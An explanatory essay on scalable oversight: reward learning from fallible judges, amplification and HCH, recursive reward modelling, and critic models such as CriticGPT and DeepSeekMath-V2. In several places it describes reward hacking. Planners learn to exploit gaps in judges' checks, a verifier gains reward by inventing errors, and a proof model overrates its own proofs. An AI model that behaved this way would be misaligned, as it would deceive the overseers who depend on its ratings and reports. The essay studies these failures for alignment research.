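A learner that knew where the judge stops checking could interpret the 55 percent differently. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal this, however many ratings the learner collects. They describe a person as a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. A pair of p and R fits the evidence if p(R) is the behaviour we observe. Every reward function is part of some pair that fits, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward.

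The judge who picks the flawed answer 55 percent of the time may hate wrong steps but be unable to see as far as step k + 1. They may also see the wrong step and not mind it, or want bad answers but be poor at choosing them. The ratings are the same in all three cases, so predicting every future rating perfectly would not help a learner tell them apart.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that some absurd explanations are about as short as any. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that they want to do exactly what they do at every moment. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and systematically fails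 to get it. These results hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones, because an account of human biases would need a lot of detail.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* describes a more ordinary version of the problem. A fully attentive judge who sees a gap of 0.2 between two answers chooses the better-looking one 55 percent of the time. A judge who sees a gap of 2 but is a tenth as attentive does the same, and a judge with a slight habit of choosing the answer on the left might too. We cannot tell these judges apart from their comparisons alone.

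Yet people work out each other's aims and mistakes every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they did not get from observation. A learner needs such assumptions too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), which models people who plan only a limited number of steps ahead, assumes that a person has the same reward function at every planning depth. A similar assumption could work for judges. Developers could give the same person three minutes for some answers and three hours for others, and attribute the difference in their judgements to depth. That would be a mistake if the extra time changed what the person wanted as well as what they noticed.

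### Judges who choose and judges who teach

Assumptions about people can also do damage. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two assumptions about how strategically people act. A literal robot assumes a *literal* person, who simply does what they want, while a pedagogic robot assumes a *pedagogic* person, who acts to teach the robot what they want.

Suppose the robot watches someone to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person is as likely to take the pavement as the grass, but a teacher walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. A pedagogic robot assumes the person is teaching, so when it sees someone on the pavement, it concludes that grass is forbidden. If the person was literal, this conclusion is much too strong. A literal robot watching a teacher makes a milder mistake, because it only concludes too little.

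Milli and Dragan prove that the second mismatch is never worse than the first, whatever the task, provided that the person and the robot share the same payoff. Write U(person, robot) for that payoff, with L for literal and P for pedagogic:

U(P, P) ≥ U(P, L) ≥ U(L, L) ≥ U(L, P)

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a teacher. The second holds because teaching a literal robot works at least as well as ignoring it. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. The proof works for any two neighbouring levels of reasoning, so if a designer is unsure which of the two levels a judge has reached, it is less risky to assume the lower one.

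They then used data from 60 people who moved through a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or dangerous. The literal robot again did better. As the proof predicts, a pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than a literal robot did with teachers.

In this experiment, some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others knew that a learner would see their moves and that they would share in the learner's points. Even with the second group, the pedagogic robot did no better than the literal one, and if anything slightly worse. One reason is that not everyone told to teach did so. The pedagogic model described only 70 percent of them better than the literal model did.

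Milli and Dragan found that a mixture of the two models predicted people's behaviour far better but did not help the robot. They also show that a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse at inferring goals. In a small constructed example, one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as its rival does, yet assigns a lower probability to the true goals behind it, 0.125 against 0.148. (The paper misprints an exponent in the second figure, but its tables give 0.148.) Developers who test a model of their judges only by how well it predicts ratings could therefore choose the wrong one.

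### Modelling what the judge believes

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp on video. A learner with access to the evaluators' beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping rather than hovering.

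In this theory, a judge values an output by adding up the *features* they care about, each multiplied by a weight. The judge rates the output based on what they believe those features to be. The learner knows both the real features and the believed ones, and has to find the weights.

The two answers from the worked case show when this succeeds. Let the first feature be useful content, with weight 1, and the second a wrong step, with weight −2.

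| Answer | Real features | Believed features | Rating | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | (1.0, 0) | (1.0, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Flawed at step k + 1 | (1.2, 1) | (1.2, 0) | 1.2 | −0.8 |
| Short, flawed at step 3 | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1) | −1.5 | −1.5 |

From the first two ratings, the learner can find the weight of useful content but not the weight w of a wrong step, because the judge never believed there was one. The third answer is short enough for the judge to catch the error. Its rating gives 0.5 + w = −1.5, so w = −2. The learner can then work out that the long flawed answer is worth 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, without the judge having to find the flaw at step k + 1.

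Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ratings determine the true values if the real features of every possible output are weighted sums of the features the judge believes they see in some set of outputs. They call a model with no ambiguity left *complete*. For simplicity, they assume the judge can state ratings as numbers, but comparisons would give the same gaps.

Without completeness, even perfect knowledge of the judge's beliefs is not enough to infer their values. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so a learner cannot tell from the ratings how the user values the two cases separately. Lang and colleagues tested a learner that knew the beliefs of a simulated user in four small cases. It found the best action in three, one of which they attribute to luck, while ordinary reward learning found it in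 none. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred values.

Nobody has a full list of the features that people care about. Lang and Forré show that a substitute list is enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows and is itself complete. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but have not tested this. Adjusting for likely biases is a cruder approach that may be easier to apply. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that this improves reward learning even when biases are detected imperfectly. In the formula, a learner could lower β for comparisons in which it suspects a hidden flaw. This would reduce the influence of mistaken ratings, but would not show the learner what the correct ratings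 are.

Recovering the right values requires stronger assumptions. The learner has to know what the judge believed about each answer and what the answer really contained, including any flaw the judge missed. The judge has to give a wrong step the same weight wherever it occurs. And every kind of flaw that matters has to appear in some answer at a depth the judge can check. Unless people can also teach the learner how to interpret their feedback, developers have to supply the knowledge of the judge's beliefs and the answers' contents. The last condition may fail whatever developers do, because some flaws can't occur in a short answer. For example, a plan for a city's water supply can fail because hundreds of small savings, each of them reasonable, leave no reserve for a drought, and a judge couldn't see that flaw in any five-step plan.

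## Amplification: answering hard questions with many short human judgements

A judge working alone would miss the lack of a drought reserve in the city's water plan, but could get help. Suppose the plan contains 243 savings, such as a smaller tank or one fewer pump. The judge divides the city into three regions and asks an assistant how much reserve the plan removes in each. Whoever answers for a region can divide it into three again. Five levels down, each question concerns a single saving and takes a few minutes to answer. Everyone above that level adds up three numbers, and the judge then subtracts the total from the city's present reserve.

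Splitting a question like this is called *decomposition*. The questions about single savings are *leaf questions*, which are small enough to answer directly. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on answers that people put together this way. They had in mind tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system, that no single person can do or judge.

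### The training loop

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger defines amplification as a person (H) answering a question with access to the model being trained (X). Training repeatedly teaches X to imitate the result. Christiano and colleagues run four processes at the same time.

1. H receives a question, puts a fixed number of sub-questions to X, and writes an answer after reading the replies. The system records every decision H makes.
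2. A second model, H′, learns to predict those decisions, including which sub-question H would ask next.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to give those answers directly, without asking anything.

At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and X can learn to answer only the questions H can answer alone. In the water example, these are questions about a single saving. Once X can answer them, H can combine three of its answers, and X learns to answer for three savings at once, then nine, then 27. The tree is used only to produce training data. The finished assistant answers directly and may use a method that no person used.

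The way H splits questions and combines replies implicitly determines what counts as a good answer, and H never scores an answer against an outside standard. Christiano and colleagues hope that X learns H's values along with the skill.

### Humans consulting HCH

If every round of imitation were perfect, X would approach an ideal called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (2018) imagines a man named Hugh with a question-answering machine that gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on.

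If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, nobody works on any of them. The chain ends only if each question is smaller, in some sense, than the one it came from. Otherwise several different machines may satisfy the definition, as Christiano accepts, and some may be bad. One reader's example is a machine whose answer brainwashes Hugh into giving that same answer. In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, Ought, a research organisation that worked on dividing up cognitive tasks, limits the recursion by giving each person a limited number of calls. That person decides how many of them each sub-question may use.

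In Ought's designs, each person has at most 15 minutes. Answering the water question takes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 people and up to 91 hours of work in total, but the longest chain from a leaf to the top contains only six people. For a harder question, one can add levels to the tree without requiring anyone to work longer or check more deeply.

The 15-minute limit is harder to enforce with real workers, because someone waiting for sub-answers can keep thinking. Ought prefers to have a new worker take over after each sub-answer. The new worker has only the notes in the workspace, so anything the first worker understood but did not write down is lost.

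### What has to hold

The question about the water plan is easy to divide because answering it means adding up the savings. But the people in the tree do this only because the judge at the top thought to ask about the reserve. If the judge had asked whether each saving was reasonable, all 243 answers would have been correct, and the judge would have approved the plan without checking the total.

Christiano and colleagues require only that decomposition help, even if it is inefficient. If ten copies of X working together do 10 percent better than one copy, X can still learn from them. The paper notes that human organisations often outperform individuals, despite office politics and conflicting incentives that copies of X would not have. This is decent evidence that dividing work can help, but people in organisations also spend years learning their jobs, which a worker with 15 minutes can't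 do.

The person must also be able to combine the replies within their limit. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a transit system. They divide the question into usefulness, cost and risks, then divide usefulness into questions about particular routes and groups of passengers, likely demand, reliability and so on. Somebody eventually has to weigh longer journeys for one neighbourhood against lower costs for everyone, and splitting the factual questions more finely doesn't make that judgement smaller. X can help with that judgement too, but only if people can divide the judgement into parts.

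Finally, the assistant has to imitate faithfully. It needs practice on every kind of sub-question that comes up, including many that nobody would care about for their own sake. Correct answers on the training questions don't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, so Hubinger's overview adds a person who oversees the assistant during training, with the assistant's help.

Strategic level matters less here than in plain reward learning as long as X only imitates, because X then gains nothing by impressing H. Christiano also describes a variant in which a system maximises the evaluation of a person who consults that same system. This brings back the incentive to exploit the person's errors, although the system also helps the person find them.

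### Five tasks with known decompositions

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five algorithmic problems. A hand-written program played the part of H.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k repeats of a shuffle? | Apply half the repeats, then the same number again | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined from other variables? | Evaluate the two variables in its definition | 6,000 |
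| Union find | Which label belongs to this item's group? | Find an item on the way to the label, then ask about that item | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first stop on the way, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all entries matching a pattern add up to? | Fill in the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

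X learned all five, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only thousands or tens of thousands of decompositions, because splitting questions is simple enough for H′ to learn from a few examples. Amplification took about twice as much computation per question.

To find the first stop between x and y, the full method for shortest paths gives X the same question, compares its answer with another candidate, such as a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever is closer. This might never end if run as an ordinary recursive procedure. It works in training because the question goes to the current version of X, and each round improves on the last version's guess. So the condition that every question must be smaller than its parent matters for defining HCH, but training can sometimes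 do without it.

These results show that the loop can be stable without an external measure of success. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show whether people can divide real problems. The program always split questions sensibly, and correct answers to its leaf questions were guaranteed. Researchers at OpenAI later used human feedback and decomposition to train models that summarise whole books, which is much closer to the intended use.

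### How errors grow

Suppose each of the 364 people in the water tree has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake, independently of the others, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. The chance of a correct final answer is then 0.99³⁶⁴, or about 2.6 percent.

If three people instead answer each question and the majority answer is used, a node fails only if at least two of them err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. The tree then gives the right answer about 90 percent of the time, for three times the work. Five people per node would raise this to 99.6 percent.

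The assumption that every error is fatal is harsh. One misread pump would rarely change the verdict on a drought reserve, and Ought notes that the damage from a bad sub-answer depends partly on how careful the people using it are. But voting is harder when a question has no single right answer. Christiano gives the example of 99 different good answers and one bad one, each equally likely. If the people with good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, no vote will get the failure rate below 1 percent. He suggests having three participants discuss the question, propose an answer each, and then approve as many of the three as they like. The discussion takes time that they would otherwise spend on the question itself.

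Voting does not correct mistakes that everybody makes. Suppose each question has a one in a thousand chance of misleading nearly everyone, perhaps because the plan states capacity in an unusual unit. Then the tree's chance of success is at most 0.999³⁶⁴, or about 69 percent, however many people vote. Copies of one person, or of one model, probably share more of their mistakes than strangers do.

Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* considers an extreme shared error, an argument so persuasive that anyone who reads it starts to sabotage the work. Consulting ten copies of the same person doesn't help, because the argument would persuade all of them. He proposes breaking questions into pieces too simple to contain such an argument. He measures the complexity of a question Q as −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that a person trying to generate random questions would produce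 Q. Ten people could produce around two million random questions a year, and he thinks they could cover the equivalent of 100 million with some effort to pick suspicious ones. He would feel fairly safe assuming that none of 10⁸ such questions contained such an argument, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

### Thinking that people cannot divide

Making questions that simple can make the answers worse. Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, raised the case of translation. A bilingual person can translate a sentence without being able to explain how, so they can't pass the skill on in pieces. Christiano proposes to divide such tasks anyway, with no translator looking at a whole sentence, and accepts that quality will fall. After enough rounds, the system may have no knowledge of French and be able only to recommend a dictionary. He hopes it could still learn to use outside sources,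 including human experts.

Dai's more abstract example uses a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that, in practice, the only way to learn the output is to run it. In it, a person's brain contains a hash function and a secret state, and the person can inspect neither. Each round, the function scrambles the state together with an input. The person can report part of the result, and the rest becomes the new secret state. Someone with enough time can run this for 1,000 rounds and report what comes out. If each helper in a tree has time for only ten rounds, the tree fails, because a helper who reaches round ten can't write down the state for the next one. A model can't learn to imitate the function either. In Dai's analogy, the function could be philosophical deliberation, and the state could be whatever deliberation draws on and changes in us that we can't describe.

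David Krueger first replied that the person at the top is like a chief executive who can ignore all the advice, so an amplified person should do at least as well as an unaided one. This is right if both have the same amount of time, but HCH is supposed to stand in for a person who deliberates for years, and the person at the top has 15 minutes. Krueger then conceded that the scheme needs some division of labour, which may not work for every problem.

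Christiano had worked through a similar obstacle, a brain that encodes a random function of a long sequence of bits. He thinks the damage depends on what the function encodes. If it is only noise, other noise could replace it without loss. If it encodes the finer points of a person's values, an assistant could manage without them for a while by avoiding anything terrible, keeping people in control and keeping up with competitors. The worst case is a function that encodes how to make accurate predictions or act effectively, because amplified systems might then lose out to systems without this limitation.

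Dai's construction makes deliberation indivisible by design, but nobody has shown that human deliberation resembles a hash function. Translation is better evidence because it is a real ability, and the results are worse when people divide the work. A bilingual reader can easily notice a bad translation, but Krueger's worry that tests cover only questions people settle quickly applies to losses that are harder to notice. Researchers could compare small trees with people who think for an hour, a day and a week, and see whether agreement declines as people think longer. This would detect gradual drift, but not a difference that appears only after months.

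### Correcting the way the tree reasons

Abram Demski objects that if we noticed a systematic flaw in how HCH reasons, we would have no systematic way to correct it. For example, everyone in the tree might trust confident sub-answers too much. Telling one of them about the flaw does not change the others, because HCH is a fixed arrangement of people with fixed habits, and each of them starts afresh.

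One reply is that the people in the tree can ask about this too. Before relying on a claim, someone can ask how much to believe it, how similar claims have turned out, and how to weigh that record. This would be very inefficient, but the definition allows it. Demski noted that amplification permits feedback at every meta-level in this sense, since the system learns to answer questions about values, about how to learn values, and about how to answer those questions. But he thinks that amplification, unlike his own proposal of recursive quantilizers, doesn't require the people in the tree to use the answers.

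Ought has a practical version of the reply. It would give each worker a command that turns the whole tree of questions and answers into data, which they can ask other workers to examine. This is meant for failures in which nobody makes a local mistake but the overall result is wrong. Ought concedes that people would have to examine a huge computation while each sees only a small part of it, which is the kind of task the tree may already be bad at. Meta-questions can therefore fix a flaw only if people reason well enough about that flaw. For example, workers who trust confident answers too much may also accept a confident but wrong answer about whether they have this problem.

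### Is there a threshold?

Some optimism about amplification rests on an analogy with computers. A very simple machine can run any program if it has a few basic operations and enough memory. Similarly, perhaps a large enough group of people can carry out any reasoning if each member is above some level of ability. *Towards formalizing universality*, also by Christiano, describes the alternative that there may be kinds of reasoning that work but that humans fundamentally can't understand.

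For pure computation, the threshold is very low. Ought points out that people who can follow simple rules and consult one another could imitate any computer, if their messages can include *pointers*, which are references to text that the reader can open or pass on unread. But the people also have to know which program is worth running. If they faithfully run a program they don't understand, its answer may have little to do with their own judgement.

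So the useful threshold must be higher. Estimates of what a tree could do vary widely. A reader asked Christiano about a tree with ten levels, in which each person has one day and can ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, though he said most people are less optimistic. The tree would use about 1.1 billion working days, or three million years of continuous work. The reader objected that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. If so, the group would have to work out the theory and explain it correctly in writing without any member understanding it.

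Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a broader complaint in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He sees no consistent set of choices that makes the whole scheme work, because answering one objection tends to make another worse. For example, giving each person a short turn suits a shallow judge and leaves less room for manipulation, but it also loses more of the abilities that people can't divide across turns.

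### What the variants can reach in theory

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger uses complexity theory to compare several proposals. He replaces the person with a polynomial-time algorithm and assumes that training finds a perfect model. A proposal reaches a class of problems if, for every problem in the class, the person has a strategy under which the perfect model always answers correctly. His follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, strengthens several of the results.

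| Proposal | Reaches at least |
|---|---|
| Imitating a person | P |
| Debate | PSPACE |
| Amplification with ordinary messages, by imitation or by approval | EXP |
| Recursive reward modelling | EXP |
| Market making (one model predicts the person's answer, another tries to change the prediction) | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP |
| Amplification or market making with pointers | R |

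EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps. NEXP contains those where every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. R contains every problem that some program is certain to solve eventually, however long it takes. The table gives lower bounds, so a proposal near the top may handle harder problems than Hubinger has shown.

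In the proof for amplification, nobody has to check more than one step of a computation. The computation runs on a simple computer that reads and writes one cell of a long tape at a time. After 2³⁰⁰ steps the tape may be far too long for anyone to read, but the number 2³⁰⁰ has only 91 digits, so a person can still ask what cell j contained at step i. The answer follows from a few facts about step i − 1, which the person asks the model for. With pointers, a person can pass on the whole tape without reading it, which removes the limit on running time.

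The theorem relies on the perfect model for everything else, and Hubinger agrees that arguments about perfect models don't automatically carry over to real ones. Polynomial time is also a poor description of what people can compute. Rohin Shah points out that he can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is a problem in P, but can solve small cases of problems that are probably outside P.

Majority voting can correct independent mistakes even in very large computations. If each voter errs 1 percent of the time, each additional voter makes a wrong majority roughly five times less likely, so 150 voters per node would be enough for a tree with 10⁹⁰ nodes. But if even one question in a thousand misled every voter, and any one error made the final answer wrong, a tree of that size would have almost no chance of giving the right answer.

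## Recursive reward modelling: judging with the help of trained critics

In the amplification example, the tree checked the city's drought reserve only because the judge at the top thought to ask about it. Recursive reward modelling gives the judge an assistant that can raise such questions. People train the assistant on an easier task, such as finding faults in plans, then use its help to rate the next system's work.

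In recursive reward modelling, as Leike and colleagues describe it, people train the first system with unaided ratings, and each system then helps them rate its successor by summarising data, supplying background information or solving parts of the evaluation. One of their examples is a system that writes fantasy novels. Rating a novel means reading all of it, but assistants could summarise the plot, check the spelling and describe how the characters develop. Most educated people could do these jobs, so they can also train assistants to do them.

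Recursive reward modelling divides up only the evaluation, so the system that writes the novel can use any method. Together, the parts of the evaluation have to cover everything that matters. If nobody assesses some aspect of the work, training may push that aspect in any direction. For example, a novel with a good plot and perfect spelling could still be copied from another book. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a list of things to assess while another looks for omissions.

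### A plan and its worst weakness

Jan Leike has explained the simplest case with a plan and a critic. One system proposes a plan x, and another names its largest weakness y. The person judges whether y really is a weakness of x and how serious it is, then rates the plan on that basis. If we simplify the rating to pass or fail, we can write φ(x, y) for "plan x passes, given weakness y". The planner earns reward when the plan passes, and the critic earns reward when it fails. The planner can be sure of winning only if

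∃x ∀y: φ(x, y)

In words, there is a plan that passes whatever weakness the critic names.

Suppose the city can spare 40 million litres of storage and still get through a dry summer. The planner proposes its 243 savings, and the critic objects that they remove 50 million litres. The judge no longer has to work out what might be wrong with the plan, but still has to check the sum of 243 numbers. A critic in a second layer can help by replying that the total counts a 12-million-litre tank twice, so the real figure is 38 million. The judge then has to look up only that tank.

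| Layers of critics | Form | What people rate in training | What the judge decides about the water plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ∃x | Plans | Is this a good plan? |
| One | ∃x ∀y | Criticisms, and plans read alongside them | Do the savings remove more than 40 million litres? |
| Two | ∃x ∀y ∃z | Replies to criticisms as well | Does the total include the same tank twice? |

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) makes the same point in terms of the polynomial hierarchy, where each layer of critics adds one level. Each layer can also reduce the number of steps the judge has to check, but it moves the judge's verdict up one meta-level. This helps more than it hurts if the judge can't add up 243 savings but can tell whether a reply answers an objection, and does the reverse if the judge loses track of who is objecting to what.

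Training also cannot guarantee the "for every" in the formula. A real critic names the worst weakness it can find and put into words, and the judge may still reject that criticism. Training therefore rewards any plan in which this particular critic finds no weakness that this particular judge accepts. Many bad plans may meet that condition, and the planner earns as much reward for them as for good ones.

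### How one error travels upward

Leike and colleagues count recursive reward modelling as a form of amplification that uses reward modelling in place of imitation. The difference matters a lot for errors, because people rate results at every layer. In ordinary amplification, the assistant copies how people divide questions and combine answers, and nobody scores the result. Leike and colleagues compare recursive reward modelling to a company in which the same user teaches employees their jobs, teaches managers how to evaluate employees, and instructs the chief executive. They think imitating expert reasoning could produce systems that are easier to interpret and trust, but might not be economically competitive.

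Every layer trains on approval, so it can exploit the judge's mistakes. The judge's strategic level therefore matters again, although it mattered little when the assistant only imitated.

For example, suppose the people who train the water critic prefer criticisms they can confirm quickly. They can confirm in a minute that pump 12 is smaller than its manual recommends, but confirming that the savings use up the reserve takes an afternoon, so busy judges mark that criticism "unclear" and rate it low. The error then spreads as follows.

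1. The critic learns to report small faults in single savings, and stops mentioning totals.
2. People use this critic to train the planner. The planner learns to make each saving look reasonable, but loses no reward for using up the reserve. The judges are also more confident than they would be without help, because a critic has examined the plan and found only trifles.
3. The planner helps people rate plans for a whole region. It has never lost reward for a missing reserve, so it has no reason to mention one, and the regional planner learns to leave it out too.

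BlueDot Impact gives a similar example, in which an evaluator prone to sycophancy helps to train a worse agent at the next layer.

A second critic would help only if it had learned from something other than the same hurried ratings. As with majority votes in amplification, extra critics can correct independent mistakes but not shared ones. Training the planner then makes the problem worse, because it favours plans with the flaws that every critic misses.

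A critic could learn about reserves from plans in which engineers had deliberately hidden a shortage, from records of past droughts, or from judges who had an afternoon to work. The critic would have to be in use before the planner's training ended, or at least before anyone used the planner as an assistant. The judge would also have to accept its criticism, because even a perfect critic would not help a judge who still marked every claim about totals "unclear".

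Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors grow from layer to layer or whether training can dampen them, perhaps with groups of agents that look for one another's mistakes. If developers could keep the errors within bounds, they could argue by induction that every system is aligned, because the first one is and each aligned system helps people train the next. In the water example, this argument fails at the first system, where the only error is the judge's own.

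### Summaries of summaries

The early experiments used models that are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The experiments are more useful as records of what people could and couldn't judge with help.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, to summarise novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised the passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. People wrote or compared summaries at every level of this tree. Above the lowest level, they worked from the model's earlier summaries instead of the book, which made each judgement more than 50 times cheaper than having someone read the whole novel.

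For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020. They gave a score of 6 out of 7 to just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries, and a score of 5 to a little over 15 percent. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than human-written ones. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because they contained the errors of all the levels below. Training on the entire tree did not help much, since a model trained only on the first few passages and one summary of them did about as well.

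When summarising a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, the model wrote that a man asked the main character for "her hand in marriage", because it had too little context to show that he wanted her hand for a dance. Anyone judging the next level would see a marriage proposal in the text to be summarised, and would probably mark down a summary that left it out. The human feedback at that level would then reinforce the mistake.

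Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let judges consult the book when the summaries were contradictory or confusing, but the models could take in too little text at once. Doing so would have caught some errors, though a judge might not have checked a marriage proposal in a Jane Austen novel, since it is neither contradictory nor confusing. Summaries can also omit something without any sign that it is missing. If small details in 30 chapters show that two characters are falling in love, each detail may be too minor for its chapter's summary, and the book's summary then leaves out the love story.

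### Noticing a flaw and stating it

Saunders and colleagues tested critics more directly by training models to imitate human critiques of short summaries. One summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

People then looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. Those with critiques found about 50 percent more flaws. Some of these extra flaws might have been imaginary, so the experiment also included summaries that people had written to mislead, each with a flaw that its writer knew about. Readers found the intended flaw 27 percent of the time alone and 45 percent with help, so even with help they missed more than half. The writers judged 71 percent of the assisted readers' critiques valid, compared with 73 percent of the unassisted readers', so the help did not make readers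 noticeably more gullible.

The model also appeared able to detect flaws that its critiques did not point out. Saunders and colleagues had it write two summaries and compared two ways of choosing the better one. In one, the model estimated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. In the other, it wrote a critique of each summary, and a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the problem was. The model's estimates led to better choices, and the gap showed no sign of shrinking in larger models. Results on artificial tasks were mixed. For instance, critiques led to better choices on addition problems, where a program could check them perfectly.

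Some of this gap has an innocent explanation. A model might recognise a careless writer's style and guess that the summary has a flaw, without knowing what the flaw is. But this still limits how much a critic can help a judge, because the "for every weakness" in the formula covers only weaknesses the critic can state. In the water case, a model might notice that a plan resembles ones that failed before and correctly predict that it will fail too. Developers could train the planner on that prediction, but the judge would then have nothing to check.

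### Critics that invent bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 and trained with human ratings to critique computer code. OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and wrote a description of each bug. They then rated critiques of the programs, knowing what a good critique should find.

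Contractors preferred the critic's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time on programs with naturally occurring errors. The critic also caught more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent 50 minutes on each program.

The planted bugs supplied the kind of independent information the water critic lacked. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse, and McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because raters agree less about critiques when nobody has told them what is wrong. However, people can plant only flaws they can think of, and the planted bugs differed from the mistakes models make by themselves.

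CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Critiques with more claims found more real bugs but also contained more false claims. People who edited the critic's work removed some of the false claims and still caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between finding real bugs and avoiding false claims would be best for training. They also did not test whether a coding model trained with the critic's help would write better programs.

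The judge still has to sort the critic's complaints. In another test, the critic examined answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, a reviewer agreed 24 percent of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors rechecked "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6 percent. The critic was clearly useful, although the comparison somewhat overstates its benefit, because the 24 percent covers only answers it had singled out. In the other 76 percent of cases, the reviewer had to read a complaint and decide that it didn't matter much or wasn't true.

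### Critiques of critiques in mathematics

Invented faults are a problem at the second meta-level. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to deal with them. They first trained a *verifier*, which reads a proof, lists its problems and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs, and the verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs.

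A verifier could earn this reward without finding the real error. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because step 9 is wrong. A verifier that invents an error in step 4 and gives the proof 0 earns the full reward. So mathematicians also scored the verifier's analyses on whether the reported problems were real and justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a *meta-verifier* on these scores and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating of its analysis, so a verifier that invents an error earns nothing if the meta-verifier rates its analysis 0.

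The average quality rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier produced both these ratings and the reward, so the ratings would also have risen if the verifier had learned to exploit the meta-verifier's mistakes. The increase alone is therefore weak evidence that the analyses improved.

The proofs are stronger evidence. Shao and colleagues used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs, and mathematicians graded them. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These scores show that the whole method works on competition problems, but not how much the meta-verifier contributed.

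The experiment also supports using separate critics. When the proof-writing model wrote and assessed a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues then made honest self-assessment worth 24 percent of the model's reward.

Human labelling became too slow as the proofs improved, so they automated it. The verifier analyses each new proof many times. Whenever an analysis reports a problem, several meta-verifications vote on whether the problem is real. The proof gets the lowest score that any analysis gave it, provided the votes confirm enough of the analyses with that score. If they confirm none of the reported problems, the proof gets full marks. Unclear cases go to experts or are discarded. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and in spot checks they agreed well with expert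 judgement.

Full marks therefore mean only that nobody has confirmed a flaw in the proof. If every analysis misses a flaw, the proof is used in training as an example of correct work, much as the plan without a reserve was.

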